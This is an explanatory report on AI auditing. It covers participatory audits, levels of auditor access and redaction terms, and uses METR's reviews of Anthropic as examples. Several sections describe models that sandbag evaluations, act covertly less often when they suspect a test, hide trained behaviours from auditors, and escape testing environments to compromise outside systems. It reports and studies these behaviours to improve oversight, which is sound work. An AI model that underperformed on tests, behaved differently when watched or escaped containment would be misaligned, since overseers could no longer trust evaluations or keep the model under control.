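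Demographic variety alone may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between people's risk ratings and their gender, age, income, education or minority status. Rating a risk is different from noticing a flaw, but the result is a reason to also include people with different experiences of the system, such as a patient, a nurse and a carer for a hospital tool. A group with one thing in common can also be too alike in other ways. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes an audit in which 16 people at a single conference looked for harms to queer communities. All of them had technical backgrounds in AI, so they may have overlooked problems that other queer people would have seen.

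More auditors also produce more false alarms. If five independent auditors each have a 5% chance of reporting a problem that does not exist, the chance of at least one false report is 23%. Someone therefore has to check each report. When the audit involves secrets, each extra person also adds some risk of a leak.

### Judging results and following up

Someone must decide whether an audit's results are acceptable, and technical training gives an auditor little special authority to do so. For example, statistics could not determine which of COMPAS's errors mattered more. Participants in the Glasgow workshops felt constrained by having to mark each aspect of a tool as a pass or a fail, and asked for a third option for effects that fit neither. Auditors could misuse this option to avoid awkward decisions, so they should have to give a reason whenever they choose it.

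People need a point of comparison to judge results. A participant in the search workshops gave the example of a pie chart, where you can't tell whether a slice is large without seeing the whole pie. An error rate of 8% means little to a patient who doesn't know how often doctors make the same mistake.

It also helps to ask people separately who might be harmed and whom developers should protect first. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, people were somewhat more likely to name veterans and parents as at risk than as a priority, while the reverse was true for poorer people. The differences for individual groups were small enough that chance could explain them.

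Affected people are especially useful after the audit because they still deal with the system once the auditors have left. They can see whether a promised fix has worked, but they need somewhere to report problems and someone obliged to answer. Participants in the search workshops wanted ways to challenge results as well as explanations of them. One compared the filters on offer to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend planning any lawsuit or campaign from the start, so that the audit collects the evidence it will need.

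### How often it happens

Auditors seem to endorse involving affected people more often than they do it. The best-known evidence, now several years old, is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) said it was critical, but only two (4%) linked to documents that showed them doing it.

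The true gap may be smaller. Some auditors could not share documents because of confidentiality agreements with their clients, and only seven shared any documentation of their methods. The survey also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically include people who run community-led audits.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, investigated why companies rarely involve the public. For *Going public* (2023), its researchers interviewed nine people from commercial AI labs and three experts on public participation between spring 2022 and the following winter. The labs involved the public only occasionally and without consistent methods. Participation took time and money, and managers had other priorities. The staff who organised it often felt cut off from the teams that built products, and commercial sensitivity limited what they could do.

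The interviewees also found it hard to involve the public in work on general-purpose models. A housing algorithm affects a fairly clear group of people, but a model that can draft a poem or a benefits decision could affect almost anyone. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these obstacles were, and the labs have changed a great deal since.

More recent research suggests that the commercial obstacles remain. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The guidance recommended participation largely to give affected communities more influence. In practice, companies involved people mainly to make products more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. The study covers AI development in general, not only audits.

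Some people inside companies have reasons to want more user involvement. Practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) said that users helped them overcome their teams' blind spots, and that evidence from users helped them argue for fairness work within their organisations.

### Tokenism, pay and competence

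Critics often say that participation is tokenistic, and some insiders agree. *Who Audits the Auditors?* quotes an internal audit lead at a social media company who described meetings with "lots of sticky notes" and perhaps a couple of product tweaks, but no changes to the model, code or data. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that companies could use participation to improve their image without changing what they do.

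But companies ignore professionals too. In the same survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that were never made. The remedy in both cases is to settle, before the audit begins, what the company must do with the findings. The company could promise to answer each one publicly by a fixed date. It might still reject them all, but its reasons would be public.

Another objection is that participants do a company's work for nothing. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues criticise bounty contests and similar schemes for leaving individual users to investigate and build a case alone. The obvious remedy is to pay people. Rezk and colleagues paid each of their 21 participants £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, or £840 in total. Finding the right people and earning their trust probably costs more. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that it often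 means "taking the train down there, and sitting with folks".

Pay does not guarantee influence, however. The Ada Lovelace Institute does not count paying workers to rate chatbots' answers as meaningful participation, because AI companies usually set the criteria themselves. People may also hesitate to criticise a company that is paying them. Professional auditors have the same problem, and paying both groups from an independent fund could help.

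The objection that most people lack the competence to audit is harder to answer. It is persuasive for designing measurements and detecting deliberate manipulation, where the workshop participants struggled, but much less so for identifying harms, which they did well. Professionals can overlook harms too. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, age, race and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half of the auditors said they considered. A sensible audit would therefore have affected people propose the harms to investigate and specialists design the measurements.

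None of these studies showed that participatory audits find more problems than expert ones. *Queering the Audits* admits that it made no such comparison, and its participants had only 30 minutes to analyse hypothetical cases. Rezk and colleagues did not give their tasks to experts either. A fair test would plant flaws in a system and give that same system to experts, affected people and mixed teams, with equal time and money.

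### Which tasks need confidential access

Most of this work needs no secrets, at least once a system is in public use:

| Task | What participants need to see | Is confidential access necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | A plain description of what the system does and to whom | Rarely |
| Deciding what counts as harm | The same description, with examples of decisions | Rarely |
| Running tests | The product | Only if the public cannot use it |
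| Judging results | The results and something to compare them with | Sometimes, if the results contain personal data or trade secrets |
| Following up | The company's promises and the current product | Rarely |

The main exception is participation before release. People in the Glasgow workshops thought affected people should ideally be involved from the design stage, when a company may not want rivals to know that the product exists. A non-disclosure agreement would protect the company, but it could stop a parent from asking other parents what they think, which is much of the reason for inviting a parent. The company could reduce this problem by ending the agreement on the day of release.

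Participants may also want to know more about how a system works. Those in the search workshops asked where the articles came from and how the system ranked them. A written summary would often answer such questions. When it does not, a specialist with confidential access can examine the system's internals for the participants, who then have to trust the specialist to pursue their question and not an easier one. If participants publish their questions before the specialist starts work, anyone can check which ones the final report leaves unanswered.

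## What auditors can find with deeper access

Specialists with confidential access can see parts of an AI system that the public cannot, but how much more they learn depends on the suspected fault. For example, sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, is hard to detect from outside. If a model that can plan a cyberattack fails the test for that ability, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

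### One suspected fault at three levels of access

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The first team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three did not, but they had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might raise suspicion. The second team, of three or four people, acted as auditors and had to identify the sandbagging models.

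With black-box access, the auditors could read the models' answers and reword the questions. But a wrong answer looks much the same whether a model doesn't know the answer or is pretending not to, and the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model convincingly. The honest models had odd habits that looked more suspicious than the sandbaggers' behavior. In an earlier practice round with cruder sandbaggers, black-box methods had mostly worked, though one sandbagger went undetected.

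With grey-box access, the auditors could also read some of each model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works on a question. They used a probe, a simple classifier that looks for activation patterns associated with deception. It correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but it also flagged honest models, and the auditors found it hard to know which readings to trust. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

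In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors had white-box access, which let them train the models further. Training on a single example of a correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

This matters less if the auditor only wants to know how dangerous a model is, since its score after training shows what it can do whether or not it was sandbagging before. The contest tested one team of auditors on models trained to underperform, so its results don't show how often auditors would catch real sandbagging.

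### The argument against black-box audits

The current debate over access largely began with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main objection to black-box access is that nobody can test more than a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault appears in one reply in 1,000. An auditor who runs 3,000 independent tests has a 5% chance of missing it (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the fault appears in one reply in 100,000, the chance of missing it is 97%, yet a chatbot that gives ten million replies a day would show it about 100 times a day.

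An auditor with white-box access can search with less guesswork for inputs that make the model fail, because they can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. This works especially well on image recognition models. It is harder with text, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

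They also give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor might suspect that a chatbot changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can read many conversations and still miss the one that would show the fault. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's internal states. If the classifier cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting to their politics, although a better classifier might have succeeded. A classifier that can tell them apart doesn't prove sycophancy, because the internal states could encode a user's politics without affecting the model's answers.

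Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them without removing the underlying flaw. When a model fails a test, the auditor learns little about the cause, so the developer may fix only that example and leave the problem in place. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access too, meaning access to code, training data, documents and the company's own test results. For instance, researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content that others had overlooked.

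The paper surveys techniques and does not compare completed audits. It shows that deeper access makes more tests possible, but it does not show that auditors with deeper access find more faults.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't say exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each covering access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

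| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training | Adds answer probabilities and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data | Adds all activations and gradients, and full control of fine-tuning |
| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards, company's assertions about its own tests | Adds detailed methods of the company's tests | Adds full internal reports and the contents of the training data |
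| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A very large jump, when release depends on the results |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues consider it the minimum under the Code, but they admit the Code is open to interpretation. They count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues counted it as white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, since an access label alone may mislead.

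Companies have often given evaluators much less time than the table suggests. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests, but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. Deeper access can save some time. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of giving the right one-word answer, a black-box evaluator needs many attempts to estimate that probability, while a grey-box evaluator can read it directly.

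In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a model with private weights. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them is Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals.

### Models that recognise a test

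Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds the newer argument that some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's written reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised the rate at which it acted covertly from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

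An auditor who can read a model's reasoning will notice some of these suspicions, but the model may not write them all down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while its internal states suggested an unspoken suspicion in 6.5%. An auditor who read only its reasoning would therefore have missed most of the cases, if Anthropic interpreted the internal states correctly. Written reasoning may also become less useful. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, warns that competition could push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text.

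Apollo Research wants evaluators to have at least access to a model's activations and raw reasoning, and the ability to fine-tune it. It also asks for parity with a company's own testers. If they can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do so too, unless the company shows that outsiders don't need to. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from better access. But parity is a reasonable demand, because without it a company could publish reassuring results from a method that no outsider can check.

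The evidence is weaker for including access to activations in every audit. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit text, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access but doesn't involve the model's internals. If an auditor alters a model's internal states to make it behave as if nobody were testing it, other behaviour may change too, so the auditor cannot be sure that the altered model behaves as the unaltered one would in use.

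### Documents, staff and incident records

Company records can help when tests of a model are inconclusive. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a superficial attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Training records would show that attempt, and the scores of the model's earlier versions might show a sudden drop.

Records matter even more when the audit covers the company itself. A sound test of one system can give a false picture of the company, which may run a riskier version internally or change the product later. Brundage and colleagues also warn that components that are safe separately can become dangerous in combination, and that a public product can be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are not.

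To avoid these errors, an auditor needs to know what systems exist and who decides how to use them. A release checklist may show that a safety team approved a model. Interviews can reveal whether the team had time to read the test results, and decision logs can show whether anyone overruled the team. Because managers may screen what auditors see, auditors should choose some of the records themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do.

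Incident records show what went wrong outside planned tests. Holz's 2026 *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this. One of these incidents was the break-in at Hugging Face, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) traces to a stage long before final testing. Even white-box access to the finished model would therefore have come too late to prevent it.

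### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The AALs describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company as well as its models, whereas Charnock's levels describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to one system, some documents and interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, any deliberate concealment |
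| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Careless practice, broken policies, selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
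| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Entirely new ways to cheat, compromised hardware suppliers |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word, and might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether it followed its release procedure.

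Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require heavy investment, but might be achievable by early 2027 and late 2027 respectively. AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

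They estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but they call these figures very uncertain. The levels are useful because auditors who use them have to state what they could have missed. But the levels are based on expert judgement and comparisons with other industries, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Each higher level adds time, staff and documents as well as access to the model, so even if a higher-level audit found more faults, that wouldn't show which of these had helped.

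### Whether more access makes audits better

Although an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, the extra access can make an audit worse in practice, because auditors have limited time and may follow the wrong clue.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was then trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

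With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, a black-box method in which a second AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals had mixed results. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, which altered a model's internal states to make it more honest, cut success to 22.3% overall. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

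Access to model internals helped in some cases. Chat alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 investigations, and a tool that picks out concepts from the model's activations raised this to eight. But two black-box tools raised it to 15. Other behaviours, such as flattery, were obvious from ordinary conversation.

These results don't justify restricting auditors to the public product. The successful black-box tools let the agent do things that most chat products don't allow, such as choosing the first words of the model's reply or making the model write the user's side of a conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't test further training, the method that worked best against sandbagging. They used a small AI model as the investigator, and a human expert or a stronger agent might make better use of the internals. The hidden behaviours came from narrow training,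 which may make them easier to find than faults that arise naturally.

Together, the two studies suggest that auditors need better methods as well as more access. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) reaches a similar view, treating training data, black-box tests and white-box tests as complementary but describing the problem of combining them as largely unsolved. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs for signs that a model is learning to scheme against its developer, but accepts that the right method is still unclear. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that even employee-like access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

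### Matching access to the question

An auditor should therefore choose the question first and then ask for the access it requires:

| Question | Access an auditor usually needs |
|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool treat men and women differently? | Black-box |
| Why does it treat them differently? | Training data and design documents, sometimes internals |
| Can a model help with a cyberattack? | Black-box, with safeguards turned off |
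| Is the model hiding that ability? | Fine-tuning, perhaps activations |
| Does the model behave better when it suspects a test? | Its written reasoning and the ability to edit it, perhaps activations |
| Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Documents, logs and interviews |
| Is the company training a model in secret? | Records of all its computing |

Discrimination is the clearest case in which black-box access is often enough, as *Gender Shades* showed. A rejected applicant who can show unequal treatment doesn't have to explain how the software produced it. Casper and colleagues object that a system can pass a simple fairness test and still be biased in its reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust a pass, especially if the developer knew the test in advance, but new tests on a wide range of cases would address much of the problem without access to the model's weights.

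Black-box audits can still involve confidential material. An auditor needs the records of real borrowers to find out whether a lender's software wrongly rejects people who would have repaid. In *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA lists such exposure of personal data among the main risks of outside access.

Auditors and companies could also agree to widen access in stages. The auditor would start with black-box tests and get deeper access only if the results raised a question it couldn't answer with those tests. The company would expose fewer secrets, but it might refuse deeper access if the first results looked bad. The contract should therefore specify which results entitle the auditor to see more.

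## What auditors may publish after confidential access

The contract that lets an auditor see a company's secrets usually also limits what the auditor can say about them. A non-disclosure clause bars the auditor from sharing anything it learns except where the contract allows it, so how much the public hears depends on those exceptions.

The company may have a right to review drafts, which helps the auditor correct mistakes but also gives the company time to prepare a response. A veto lets the company stop publication. A right of redaction lets it remove specified information, which might mean anything non-public or only a few listed categories, such as customer data. Some contracts also let the auditor tell readers that the company removed something and whether it mattered.

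Even if a company can remove any non-public fact from a report, a veto would give it more power, because readers can see the gaps in a published report but may never hear of a blocked one. Suppose an auditor stages 20 attacks on a company's monitoring system, and the system misses 10. If the company vetoes the report, the public learns nothing. If the company can only redact and the auditor can't comment on the redactions, readers might learn that the auditor tested the monitoring and assume that the result was good. If the auditor can comment, readers still don't learn how many attacks the system missed, but they learn that the company removed a result that affected the auditor's conclusion, and they can ask about it.

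### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause certain kinds of catastrophe, and it has asked METR to review several of these reports. For a review published in October 2025, METR saw drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions. It concluded that the reasons Anthropic gave publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately.

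Readers can't check that judgement without seeing the missing passages, but they can at least know how the auditor reached it. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* set out four criteria, which METR had also used the previous October:

1. What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Does the auditor agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
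3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Do any of the redactions bear on a point where the auditor disagrees with the company?

Anthropic had removed five passages. It said it removed four to protect intellectual property, and METR broadly agreed, although it thought one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic said it removed the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a further reason. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better, but it thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm to itself.

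The fourth criterion is the most useful to a reader, because the number of redactions is a poor guide to their importance. A company could remove 50 passages that make no difference to the conclusion, or one that would overturn it. In this case, METR said the redacted information did not have a large influence on its conclusions.

These criteria covered only material that Anthropic had removed from its report. METR had also asked the company more than two dozen questions, and it did not assess whether each answer should have been public. Some of the answers changed its review. For example, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was less inclined than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR had objected that nobody had explained why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation in private, so readers know that the explanation satisfied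 METR but not what it was.

The review did make other private answers public. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had found flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Those flaws made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. If a company leaves such facts out of its first draft, it never has to redact them, so an auditor who comments only on redactions can miss important omissions.

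### Keeping a record of the first draft

When an auditor criticises a draft, the company may correct the text before anyone else reads it. This improves the report but can hide how poor it was at first. METR (2026) addressed this in March by publishing separate reviews of two versions of the sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences.

The benefit was clearer in May, when METR reviewed another section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger that AI might automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It said Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the section and also reviewed the planned changes, but it recommended that readers use the review of the original. Readers would have learned much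 less about the quality of Anthropic's original argument from the updated review alone.

Companies have sometimes had more control over the auditor's own words. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that also appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this at the top, but readers would need both the first draft and the final text to see any changes Anthropic made.

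### Four companies and the option to leave silently

An auditor who studies several companies can publish a finding about the industry without exposing any one company's secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date as a courtesy and made minor changes in response to their comments.

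METR placed a statement about redactions at the top of the public version. It said that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. However, METR acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective.

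METR also let any company withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left, and withdrawals could have made the industry look safer than it was. For example, if eight companies joined, four had serious problems, and two of those four withdrew, the published report would show serious problems at a third of the companies (two of six) instead of half.

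Naming the participants at the start would solve this, since anyone could then notice a missing company, but some companies might then refuse to join. Letting companies withdraw silently was a defensible way to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt, but it would be a bad rule for an audit the public relied on.

Factors other than formal terms also influenced what METR published. METR said its need for good working relationships with companies, which raises doubts about its independence, had affected how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons can leave out information that a customer or regulator might well want, such as which company had the worst safeguards.

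### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over what one group of auditors could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants such auditors, known as embedded evaluators, to share evidence and reasoned conclusions in place of the sensitive information it cannot publish itself.

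The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the terms in detail. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged communications and details of its models' architecture, though it may share architectural details when they are especially relevant. It distinguishes three levels of evaluator:

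| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in defined categories and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
| 3 (METR's embedded team) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | The same as at level 2 |

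In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

The defined categories are better than a right to remove anything non-public, because an auditor can object that a particular fact falls outside them. But as 春夏冬 notes, Anthropic makes the final decision about what falls into a category. If METR disagrees, it can say so publicly and tell readers how much access it had, but it cannot publish the disputed fact. A neutral person, bound to secrecy and chosen by both sides, could settle such disputes without either party having to trust the other.

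*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, shows how much METR could sometimes say under the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. In response to comments, METR made small changes to the wording and improved the methods of an experiment, but it did not change its conclusions.

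METR also commented in its review on what Anthropic had left out of its public risk report. It recommended releasing four pieces of information, according to 春夏冬. The private version contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring system had responded. Because of these examples, METR thought some routes to sabotage were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than a reader of the public version would suppose. This kind of comment is valuable because it tells readers whether the redacted evidence is reassuring or alarming, which they can't learn from an auditor who only calls a redaction "important".

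### One finding from private report to newspaper

The question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what can happen to a finding on its way to the public:

1. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.
2. In the private version, Anthropic was less definite. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.
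3. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In a wider investigation, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models.
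4. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR wrote. METR had the right to disclose that it had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.
5. On 5 November, METR published two documents. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".
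6. The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave the results of the wider investigation. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
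7. In its summary of the story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction to well-specified tasks had gone.

METR describes the redaction right in step 4 more broadly than the defined categories Anthropic announced in October. The investigation began in August, before that announcement.

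The published documents show that the public risk report had made the case against a factor of two sound firmer than Anthropic privately thought it was, which nobody outside could have known without METR's review. METR's published analysis of benchmark scores put the increase at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said its overall judgement rested on more than benchmarks, but it still would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The unpublished evidence evidently did not settle the question, and METR confirms that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

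The cause of the speed-up is harder to judge from outside. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but Brinsa notes that outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to compare the possible explanations. A researcher who would have estimated 40% after reading the same documents cannot discover that they disagree with METR. METR's own team was not unanimous about the main estimate.

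Readers also cannot infer that Anthropic was hiding something discreditable. The best evidence that research has sped up may be a description of the methods responsible, which is also likely to be the most commercially sensitive evidence. That may explain why Anthropic removed so much here but nothing from the October review, even though it had a veto over that one. The subject of an audit can affect what readers see as much as the contract terms do.

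### Whether a verdict is enough

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that when auditors assess the risk that people lose control of AI, outside scientists should be able to see enough evidence to interpret it for themselves, and should have to trust only that the auditor isn't lying. The usual argument for confidential audits is that the public can rely on a trusted auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, doubts that this works for loss of control, arguing that companies' claims about the risk are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. A verdict therefore depends heavily on the auditor's judgement.

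Cotra adds that published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety work, which is hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. It also lets outsiders tell a rigorous auditor from an overly friendly one. If auditors publish only verdicts, a company could choose the friendliest auditor without outsiders noticing.

Although OpenAI could redact the Hugging Face report, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as its investigators can, even without the prompts and code they used. Cotra is judging the investigators' own work, but the example suggests that a report can still be informative when the company has a right to redact it. An incident may also be easier to describe than a research method, because much of the account covers what went wrong rather than how to build a better model.

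Anthropic defends its redactions by saying that the missing details could speed up other AI developers. Withholding them clearly benefits Anthropic, but it might also benefit the public. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing those details could increase the danger the report describes.

That defence is weaker against readers who don't build AI. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White did not offer a compromise, such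 as letting a few members read the report in a locked room. A leak from Parliament would harm Anthropic, but so would a leak from METR, and Anthropic accepted that risk.

### Published audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators must receive a platform's yearly audit report in full, so the platform could not give them the answer that Anthropic gave the committee.

The Act also gives the auditor rights that a voluntary contract may not. Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays the auditor but must give it access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor must keep what it learns confidential, but this duty must not obstruct the audit or the Act's transparency rules. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must also recommend changes, and the platform has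 a month to say how it will act on them or explain why it won't. Article 42 requires the platform to publish the audit report and this response within three months of receiving the report.

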